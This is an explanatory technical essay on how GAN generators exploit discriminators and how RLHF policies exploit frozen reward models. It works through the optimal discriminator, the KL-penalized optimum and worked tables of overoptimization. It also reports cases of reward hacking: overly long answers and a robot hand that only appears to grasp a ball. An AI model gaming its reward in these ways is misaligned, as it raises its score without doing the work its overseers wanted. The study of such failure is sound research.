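# What GAN discriminator exploitation teaches about policies trained against reward models

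## How GANs and RLHF each train against a learned critic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data, most famously images, that resembles a collection of real examples. It trains two neural networks together, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to tell those samples from real data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model to people's preferences, also uses two networks. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model, called the policy, then trains to raise that score.

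GANs and RLHF both use a learned critic because nobody can write down a formula for a convincing photograph or a helpful answer. A critic is a network whose score is used to train another model or to choose among its outputs. Critics make mistakes, and training to raise the score will exploit those mistakes as readily as it will produce real improvements. Researchers have studied this problem in GANs since 2014, about five years longer than they have applied RLHF to large language models. How many of their findings apply to RLHF depends on the details of the two training loops.

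### The GAN loop

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs by comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers, drawn from a simple distribution $p_z$, and turns it into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. Different vectors give different images, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images, although it provides no direct way to compute the probability of a particular image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data.

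Both networks train on a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over real images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ the average over random vectors drawn from $p_z$. The discriminator raises $V$ by outputting values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. The generator affects only the right-hand term, and it lowers $V$ by producing images that the discriminator scores highly. One network's gain is the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum, or minimax, game. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity on both sides the game has one solution, in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

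Training approximates this game by alternating updates:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, turn them into images with the generator, and draw an equally large batch of real images.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one small step that raises $V$ on these two batches.
3. Draw fresh noise vectors, pass them through the generator and then the discriminator, and adjust only the generator's weights by one small step that lowers $V$.
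4. Go back to the start.

The original GAN algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but the experiments in "Generative Adversarial Nets" used one, which requires the least computation. The algorithm doesn't train the discriminator to completion each time because doing so would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. Alternating between discriminator and generator steps keeps the discriminator close to its best response as long as the generator changes slowly.

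In the generator's update, the gradient (the direction of steepest change) runs backwards from the discriminator's output, through the discriminator's layers, to the pixels of the generated image and then to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, since pieces of the training data cannot pass directly into the generator's weights.

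In practice, the generator's objective differs from the one in the formula. Early in training the generated images are obviously fake, so $D(G(z))$ is close to 0, where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat. If the discriminator outputs 0.01, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the raw score, before the final squashing function, has size 0.01, whereas the slope of $\log D$ is 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which keeps the same fixed point and gives a far stronger signal at the start. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the minimax version as mostly of interest for theory. Training may also fail to find the ideal solution, even though one exists. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the classical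 convergence conditions fail with neural networks on both sides, and that alternating gradient steps are a practical method with no guarantee of reaching the equilibrium.

### The RLHF loop

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Most later work follows the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

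OpenAI first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, training it to imitate good responses written by a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model is the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

Next come the human comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers saw between four and nine responses and ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a single screen yielded anywhere from 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

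$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that labelers should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is the same kind of loss that the discriminator uses, logistic classification, applied to pairs of responses where the discriminator handles one image at a time. Only differences count: adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, and Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also puts no direct constraint on responses unlike any in the comparisons.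 What the reward model outputs there is a matter of how the network happens to generalize.

Then the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how much the policy can change in each update. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels.

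The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model from which it started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and starting model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If a policy kept only a tenth of the starting model's responses, measured by probability, and left their relative proportions alone, it would have moved $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

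Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs near those that the reward model saw in training. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept the passage coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the starting model, depending on the random seed, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the penalized objective as Bayesian inference, which updates the starting model in light of the reward.

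The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this formula as the typical RLHF objective, and justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The loop also does what its designers hoped, at least at moderate strength. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

### What going wrong looks like

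Exploitation means raising a critic's score through its errors, without improving the quality it was supposed to measure. In reinforcement learning, this is usually called reward hacking. Overoptimization is the stage at which the critic's score still rises while true quality falls. Considerable exploitation can occur before this stage, because real improvements may outweigh the false ones for a while.

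In a familiar example of GAN failure, a generator trained on images of all ten handwritten digits ends up drawing only zeros. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this can happen if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, and they called it "the Helvetica scenario". A fixed discriminator scores some images higher than others, so the generator gains by mapping every noise vector to one of the high-scoring images. Each zero may look realistic, and because the discriminator scores images one at a time, it doesn't directly penalize the lack of variety. In a healthy run, the next few discriminator updates lower the score of zeros, because zeros have become a sign that an image is generated, and the generator has to change what it draws.

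In RLHF, a common failure is an answer that is too long. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by adding words. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report seeing this in the InstructGPT setting, where answers were very long when people would have preferred short ones.

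Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately over-optimized policies against an early reward model. They trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that a higher score meant a worse summary. Gao and colleagues later measured this rise and fall in detail, using a large reward model in place of the human labelers. They called its score the gold reward and called the score used to train the policy the proxy reward.

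Some errors come from the human labelers, before the reward model is trained. A robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked this, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. In cases like these, the reward model may have correctly predicted the labelers' judgments, and the judgments themselves were at fault. Gao and colleagues treat this as an additional source of overoptimization that their experiments do not capture. It has no obvious counterpart in a GAN, where the labels "real" and "generated" are correct by construction.

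### Where the loops differ

| | GAN | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic learns to judge | Whether a sample is real or generated | Which of two responses a labeler would prefer |
| Where its labels come from | The trainer's own record of which samples are real | Human comparisons, or an AI model's comparisons |
| When it changes | Throughout training, in alternation with the generator | Before policy training; usually frozen after that |
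| What the other model receives | The critic's gradient | A score for each finished response |
| Where the other model starts | Random weights | A pretrained language model, fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| What holds it near that start | Nothing | A KL penalty, sometimes with continued training on pretraining text |

The labels matter most. A discriminator's labels cost nothing, because the trainer knows which images came from the dataset and which came from the generator. With batches of 100 real and 100 generated images, each discriminator step gets 200 correct labels, for as long as training runs. The labels don't measure quality, so a dull, badly lit photograph from the dataset is still labeled real.

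A reward model's labels depend on someone deciding which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues' summarization dataset held about 65,000 comparisons, and their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Labelers also disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers from outside the training group, the models predicted the preferred response in 69.6% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing would give 25%. Developers can reduce this work by having a language model make the comparisons. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys this source of reward among others. The resulting labels are still judgments, and the language model makes errors of its own.

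A discriminator learns to distinguish real data from the current generator's output, so its correct output for a given sample can change whenever the generator does, and even a perfect discriminator goes out of date. Human preferences don't change merely because the policy has improved, so a perfect reward model would never need retraining. Real reward models go out of date for a different reason, described by Ziegler and colleagues, because they are trained on one model's outputs and then used to score a policy whose outputs have since changed.

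A GAN's generator also gets more detailed feedback from its critic than an RLHF policy does. For every pixel, the generator receives the direction of change that raises the discriminator's output. A policy samples its tokens at random, which blocks the ordinary gradient, so PPO uses only the reward model's score, a single number for the entire response. This should make a reward model's errors harder to find than a discriminator's, since the policy must first happen to sample a response that benefits from one. Once it has, the lack of a gradient gives little protection, because the update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

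A new generator outputs noise, so there is no reason to keep it close to its initial state. It is constrained instead by the real data, which enters every discriminator update and so penalizes the generator for drifting away. A policy starts out fluent, and the KL penalty protects the abilities it already has. In most of their models, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in updates on the original pretraining text to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. Both constraints tie the policy to old text, and neither gives the reward model any information about what the policy has started to write.

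### Two critics under one description

Gao and colleagues already link these two critics at the start of their paper. They cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and say that the effect arises with "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models". "Static" roughly describes reward models, but a discriminator changes with every round of GAN training. The word fits only a discriminator that someone has removed from training, frozen, and then optimized or selected against.

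Developers sometimes update reward models too. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect comparisons on the newest policy, then use them to train a new reward model and a new policy, though most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. Some researchers retrain the reward model during the run itself, and the benchmark paper *B-Pref* (2021) warns that the reward function then changes while the policy is training. They still do this much less often than a GAN updates its discriminator. In their runs with retraining, Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model 20 times over two million training episodes.

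One family of methods sits squarely in between. In adversarial reward learning, which Yu and colleagues describe, the reward model learns from expert demonstrations with no comparisons at all. The trick is to build it into a discriminator:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))}{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)) + q(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, $q(\tau)$ the probability that the current policy produces it, and $Z$ a constant that makes the exponentials sum to one. The discriminator fits $R$ by learning to separate the expert's sequences from the policy's. A reward model can therefore be trained without human judgments and updated at every step, as in a GAN. But it learns only from what the expert did, so the most it can reward is imitation of the expert. Developers who use RLHF in its usual form pay for human judgments of quality because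 they want responses better than the demonstrations, and the expense of those judgments is a large part of why they keep the reward model fixed.

Some findings about GANs describe what happens when a generator optimizes against a critic that stays fixed between updates. These should also apply to a frozen reward model, perhaps with more force, because no update corrects its errors. Other findings involve two networks changing at once, and may not apply to RLHF unless someone retrains the reward model during the run. Published GAN results are not sorted this way, so a reader has to check whether each one depends on the critic changing.

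## Theory: what the best response to a fixed critic is

Much of GAN theory comes from fixing one network and working out the best response for the other. When the generator is fixed, there is a formula for the ideal discriminator. The best response to a fixed discriminator is a generator that exploits it completely. Training a policy against a frozen reward model poses this second problem, with a penalty added.

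### The optimal discriminator

Suppose there are finitely many possible outputs. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of output $x$ in the real data and $q(x)$ for its probability under the generator. The quantity that the discriminator maximizes is then a sum with one term per output:

$$V = \sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues maximize each term separately. The slope of a term with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1-D(x))$, which is zero when

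$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the density ratio, and its logarithm is the discriminator's raw score before the final sigmoid. An ideal discriminator therefore measures how much the current generator underproduces an image, not how good the image is. Even a flawless image gets an output of one third if the generator makes it twice as often as it occurs in the real data.

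As a running example, suppose there are three outputs, with data distribution $p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and generator distribution $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The generator makes the first output too often and the others half as often as it should. The density ratios $p/q$ are 0.57, 2 and 2, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.36, 0.67 and 0.67.

The derivation assumes that $D(x)$ can be chosen independently for every $x$, which the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* makes explicit in an exercise. A neural network can't do this, because changing its weights to fix one score changes others too. The formula is also undefined where $p$ and $q$ are both zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their proof doesn't need a value there, but a trained network still outputs some number, and a generator that later moves into that region trains on it.

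### What the equilibrium result assumes

Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives

$$V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to the distribution halfway between them. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. A generator that always faces an ideal discriminator is thus reducing a genuine distance to the data, and the lowest possible value, $-\log 4$ or about $-1.39$, means a perfect match. In the three-output example $V$ is about $-1.29$.

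Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution moves in sufficiently small steps. Under those conditions the generator's problem is convex, so it can't get stuck in a false minimum. Real training adjusts the generator's weights, so it can't move the distribution as freely. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and justified using neural networks by how well they perform in practice. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* states outright that finite models and finite samples invalidate the ideal analysis, and that the discriminator's loss may track visual quality poorly.

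In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) examined how much of the theory still holds when the discriminator is finite. They first showed that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the distance an ideal discriminator measures, is useless on finite data. The divergence between a Gaussian distribution and a random sample drawn from it is $\log 2$, its maximum, because a discriminator with no limits can memorize the sample points. Measured on samples, a generator that had learned the distribution perfectly would therefore get the worst possible score, while one that had memorized the training set would get the best.

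A discriminator with $N$ parameters measures something weaker, which Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance. This is the largest gap between two distributions that any discriminator of that size can find. The distance measured on samples is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with high probability, once the number of samples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{c\,N\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi N/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

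where $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$, $L$ and $L_\phi$ bound the size and steepness of the functions involved. The proof works by counting discriminators. Nearby parameter settings give almost identical discriminators, so a finite grid of settings can stand for all of them, and this many samples give the right average score for every discriminator on the grid at once.

If every discriminator of this size gives nearly the same average on a sample of $m$ images as on the full distribution, then a generator can output only those $m$ images and no such discriminator will measure a gap larger than $\epsilon$. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

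This result is weaker than it may sound. With a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $N/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images, before the constant and the logarithm. CelebA, a face dataset that Arora and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 200,000. The theorem shows that a generator can fool every discriminator of a given size without matching the data, but not that an ordinary discriminator would miss a collapse onto ten faces. Using a bigger discriminator involves a tradeoff. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that a small enough set of discriminators generalizes from samples whatever the size of the generator, but a set that can separate any two distributions has to be very rich.

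Arora and colleagues also proved that the generator can win this weaker game. If a generator network can be set to produce any single image, then a mixture of roughly $N/\epsilon^2$ such networks, up to a logarithmic factor, keeps every $N$-parameter discriminator within $\epsilon$ of random guessing, whatever the real data look like. A single network with roughly $N^2$ parameters can imitate the mixture. Arora and colleagues tested a much smaller version, with five generators and five discriminators, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, rose from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single pair of about the same total size reached 7.34.

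The counting argument applies to any set of networks, including reward models. A frozen reward model is the extreme case, a set with one member. It cannot distinguish between two policies with the same average score, even if one gives the same answer every time.

### The best response to a frozen critic

If the generator can choose any distribution $q$, its best response to a fixed critic is to put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or to spread it in any way among outputs that tie for highest. With a fixed score $s(x)$, the generator's average score is $\sum_x q(x)s(x)$. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value only if all the weight is on outputs with the highest score. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves this for the Wasserstein GAN, a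 variant whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The same argument applies to the original GAN because the generator's objective rises with the discriminator's output $D(x)$.

This can happen even when the critic is correct. In the three-output example, the discriminator is ideal, but the generator's best response to it still drops the first output, which makes up 40% of the real data. The discriminator gave that output a low score because the old generator produced too much of it. Once the new generator stops producing it, an updated discriminator would score it 1, but a frozen one still scores it 0.36.

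Updating the critic brings the lost output back, but the generator may still not converge. Arora and colleagues give an example where the real data are three evenly spaced points on a circle. The generator places three points of its own, so it could match the data exactly. The discriminator places three narrow bumps, and its score is their average height. The two sides take turns moving to their best responses. If the generator starts with all its points at one real location, the discriminator puts its bumps on the other two. One of those locations gets at least two of the three bumps, so the generator moves all its points there. Then the discriminator moves its bumps away again. The generator keeps moving from one real location to another and never covers all three at once.

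Smaller steps can help. Flokas and colleagues prove that continuous gradient training converges to the equilibrium in an idealized version of the original GAN, where both players have a separate parameter for each output and every output occurs in the data. Their model also differs from the circle in ways other than step size, so the comparison doesn't show that small steps alone make the difference. Small steps don't give the same protection against a frozen reward model, because it never changes in response to the policy, however slowly the policy moves.

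Flokas and colleagues also asked which discriminator does best if it is fixed before the generator is optimized. In the Wasserstein version, the discriminator's objective is its average score on real data minus its average score on generated data. The generator's best response is to produce only outputs with the highest available score, so the objective becomes an average minus a maximum, which is at most zero. A constant score achieves zero. The safest fixed critic therefore gives everything the same score, which provides no training signal to the generator. A reward model is also fixed before the policy is optimized, but it is useless unless its scores differ, so any protection against exploitation has to come from a limit on the policy.

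### The optimum with a KL penalty

RLHF supplies that limit with its KL penalty. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the average penalized reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

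Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

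Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because $Z$ absorbs the constant. The optimum depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the collapsed best response of the previous section.

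A real policy network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, in which case the direction of the KL divergence matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ rises sharply when the policy produces outputs that $\pi^*$ makes very improbable, but only mildly when the policy leaves out some of the outputs $\pi^*$ would produce. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano et al., 2016) describes the result as mode-seeking, meaning that the model covers as many kinds of good output as it can but accepts lower diversity to avoid bad ones. We should therefore expect some loss of variety even with a penalty, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

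### Three outputs and one frozen score

The three-output example shows what the penalty can do. Train an ideal discriminator against the starting generator $q$, freeze it, and use its raw score $r = \log(p/q)$ as the reward, with $q$ as the reference. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(x) \propto q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two factors of $q$ cancel and the policy is exactly $p$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are $p^2/q$, or 0.229, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.16, 0.56 and 0.28. In the table, "misplaced probability" is the share of probability that would have to move to another output to match the real data.

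| Penalty | Resulting distribution | Average frozen score | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) | −0.184 | 0.300 |
| $\beta = 2$ | (0.555, 0.297, 0.148) | −0.002 | 0.155 |
| $\beta = 1$ | (0.400, 0.400, 0.200) | 0.192 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | (0.160, 0.560, 0.280) | 0.493 | 0.240 |
| $\beta$ approaching 0 | (0, 0.667, 0.333) | 0.693 | 0.400 |

The frozen score rises with each row of the table, while the match to the data improves and then gets worse. This is overoptimization, even though the critic was correct about the distributions it was trained on. In the last row, the policy is further from the data than it was before training. Without the penalty, even the 2:1 split between the second and third outputs would be arbitrary, because their scores tie.

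Why does $\beta = 1$ work? The penalized reward for an output is then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

which is the raw score of an ideal discriminator trained against the current policy. The penalty makes the same correction that retraining would have made. An exact frozen critic can therefore be enough, provided that the pull towards the reference has the right strength. The critic does have to be exact on everything the policy might produce, including outputs that the starting model almost never made and that few training samples would have covered.

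A reward model trained on preferences doesn't determine the right value of $\beta$. Differences between its scores reflect the odds that a labeler prefers one response to another, so their scale depends on how consistent the labelers are. That scale doesn't determine how often a good policy should give each answer. Because the scores aren't log density ratios, there is no $p$ to recover, and developers have to find $\beta$ by trying values and checking the results against some better measure of quality.

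### How an error grows

Suppose the frozen discriminator overrates the third output by one point on the raw scale, assigning it a probability of 0.84 when the correct value is 0.67. An error of size $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the affected output by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

| Penalty | Factor on the odds | Third output, correct score | Third output, score one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.65 | 0.148 | 0.223 |
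| $\beta = 1$ | 2.72 | 0.200 | 0.405 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 7.39 | 0.280 | 0.742 |
| $\beta$ approaching 0 | Unlimited | 0.333 | 1.000 |

The third output's true share is 0.2. At $\beta = 1$, which gave the correct shares with the exact critic, this one error doubles that share. At $\beta = 0.5$, the third output makes up most of what the policy produces. A discriminator retrained on that policy would ideally lower its score for the third output to 0.21, and the generator would then produce it less often, but a frozen critic's score stays at 0.84.

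Underestimating an output's reward does less damage than overestimating it. Underrating the third output by a point at $\beta = 1$ cuts its share from 0.2 to 0.084, and no underestimate can shift more probability than the output's own share. An overestimate can draw probability from every other output. This matters a great deal for language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses that the starting model would hardly ever give. For a garbled response that appears once in a million samples to gain as much weight as a normal response that appears nearly every time, it needs a reward lead of $\beta\log(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$ points. The reward model would have to be wildly wrong to produce that lead at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ an excess of 1.4 points is enough, although training would still have to sample the response first.

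### Formal links between GANs and reinforcement learning

Several authors have shown that GAN training is a form of reinforcement learning. Most of their proofs rely on the critic having examples to imitate, so those proofs don't establish that GAN theory covers RLHF.

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) constructs a GAN as an actor-critic method, in which a policy, the actor, trains together with a second network that estimates the policy's future reward. (Reinforcement learning calls this second network the critic, a narrower use of the word than in this section.) The actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if it showed the real one and 0 otherwise. A network that learns to predict the reward from the displayed image is a discriminator.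 For this setup to match a GAN, the actor must be unable to see the real image, which it could otherwise copy, and must skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

The actor in this environment can't influence the reward, and Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial character of GANs to this. The actor's expected reward is one half whatever it generates. The discriminator learns which features go along with reward, the actor moves towards those features, the reward doesn't rise, and the discriminator lowers its estimate. RLHF is different because a policy that writes better answers does get more approval from people. The reward model also has a different role from the discriminator. The discriminator is trained on true rewards throughout, whereas a frozen reward model replaces them, and training receives no more of them. Pfau and Vinyals's warning about actor-critic methods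 in general still applies to RLHF, though. A policy optimized against a wrong estimate may never explore enough to produce the data that would correct it.

Finn and colleagues proved a tighter equivalence, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the expert chooses a sequence of actions $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. Their proof uses the adversarial reward learning discriminator, whose raw score is $R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$, where $Z$ is the normalizing constant for $\exp(R)$ and $q$ is the generator's probability. This discriminator is optimal when $\exp(R)/Z$ equals the expert's distribution, which doesn't depend on the generator. An ideal $R$ therefore stays correct however the generator changes. Only the $\log q$ term needs updating, and it can be calculated without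 retraining.

With this discriminator and a generator loss that sums the two common GAN losses, the generator maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. On a finite set of outputs, this is the RLHF objective with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, so its optimum is proportional to $\exp(R)$ and reproduces the expert. Finn and colleagues thought that the discriminator's independence from the generator might make training considerably more stable, but they derived the method without testing this. The method needs a generator whose probabilities are easy to compute, which rules out ordinary image GANs but not language models.

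Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied a GAN to imitation without this special discriminator. Their method compares occupancy measures, which *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) defines as the distribution over states and actions that a policy encounters as it acts. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy trains to produce pairs that look like the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

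$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{JSD}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ its weight. This is the GAN equilibrium result moved to behavior, with a bonus for randomness. As Finn and colleagues point out, the reward stays hidden inside an ordinary discriminator and can't be recovered, so the user throws the discriminator away and keeps the policy. Freezing it for later use would make little sense, since at an ideal match it outputs one half everywhere. An exact $R$ from Finn and colleagues' version could be frozen and used again, with the entropy term in place.

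Both of these methods learn from demonstrations, so they can guarantee only imitation. Yu and colleagues put learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences in separate classes, and the mathematics supports the division. Comparisons between responses don't provide samples from a target distribution, so there is no density ratio to correct the policy when it produces too much of something, and no equilibrium at which it should stop. But the two best-response formulas, concentration on the highest score and reweighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$, hold for any fixed score, whether it came from a discriminator, an expert's demonstrations or human preferences. With any such score, errors also grow as $\beta$ falls.

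## Theory: why limiting the critic's slope stabilizes GAN training

The equilibrium results assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, but GAN training gets worse when developers try to train it that far. A nearly ideal discriminator separates real from generated images so sharply that its output hardly changes when an image improves a little, which leaves the generator with no direction. Most remedies limit the discriminator's slope, which is how fast its score changes as its input changes.

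### A perfect discriminator is flat

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives a geometric explanation. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 pixel values can reach only a thin surface, of at most 100 dimensions, inside the space of all images. Real photographs probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two curves drawn at random on a page cross at isolated points. The paper proves that there is then a discriminator that outputs exactly 1 on almost every real image and 0 on almost every generated one. This discriminator is constant in a small neighborhood around each of those images, so its gradient there is zero.

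This happens however good the images are. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two surfaces is $\log 2$, its maximum, even if they are a hair's breadth apart. If a trained discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one, in value and slope together, the gradient that reaches the generator's weights is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the weights affect the images. A better discriminator therefore means a weaker signal. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an ordinary convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. It reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator from the longest run, whose images were remarkably good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude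 over 4,000 discriminator steps. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) traces the vanishing gradient more directly to the use of finite samples, which fits the earlier result that an unlimited discriminator can memorize them.

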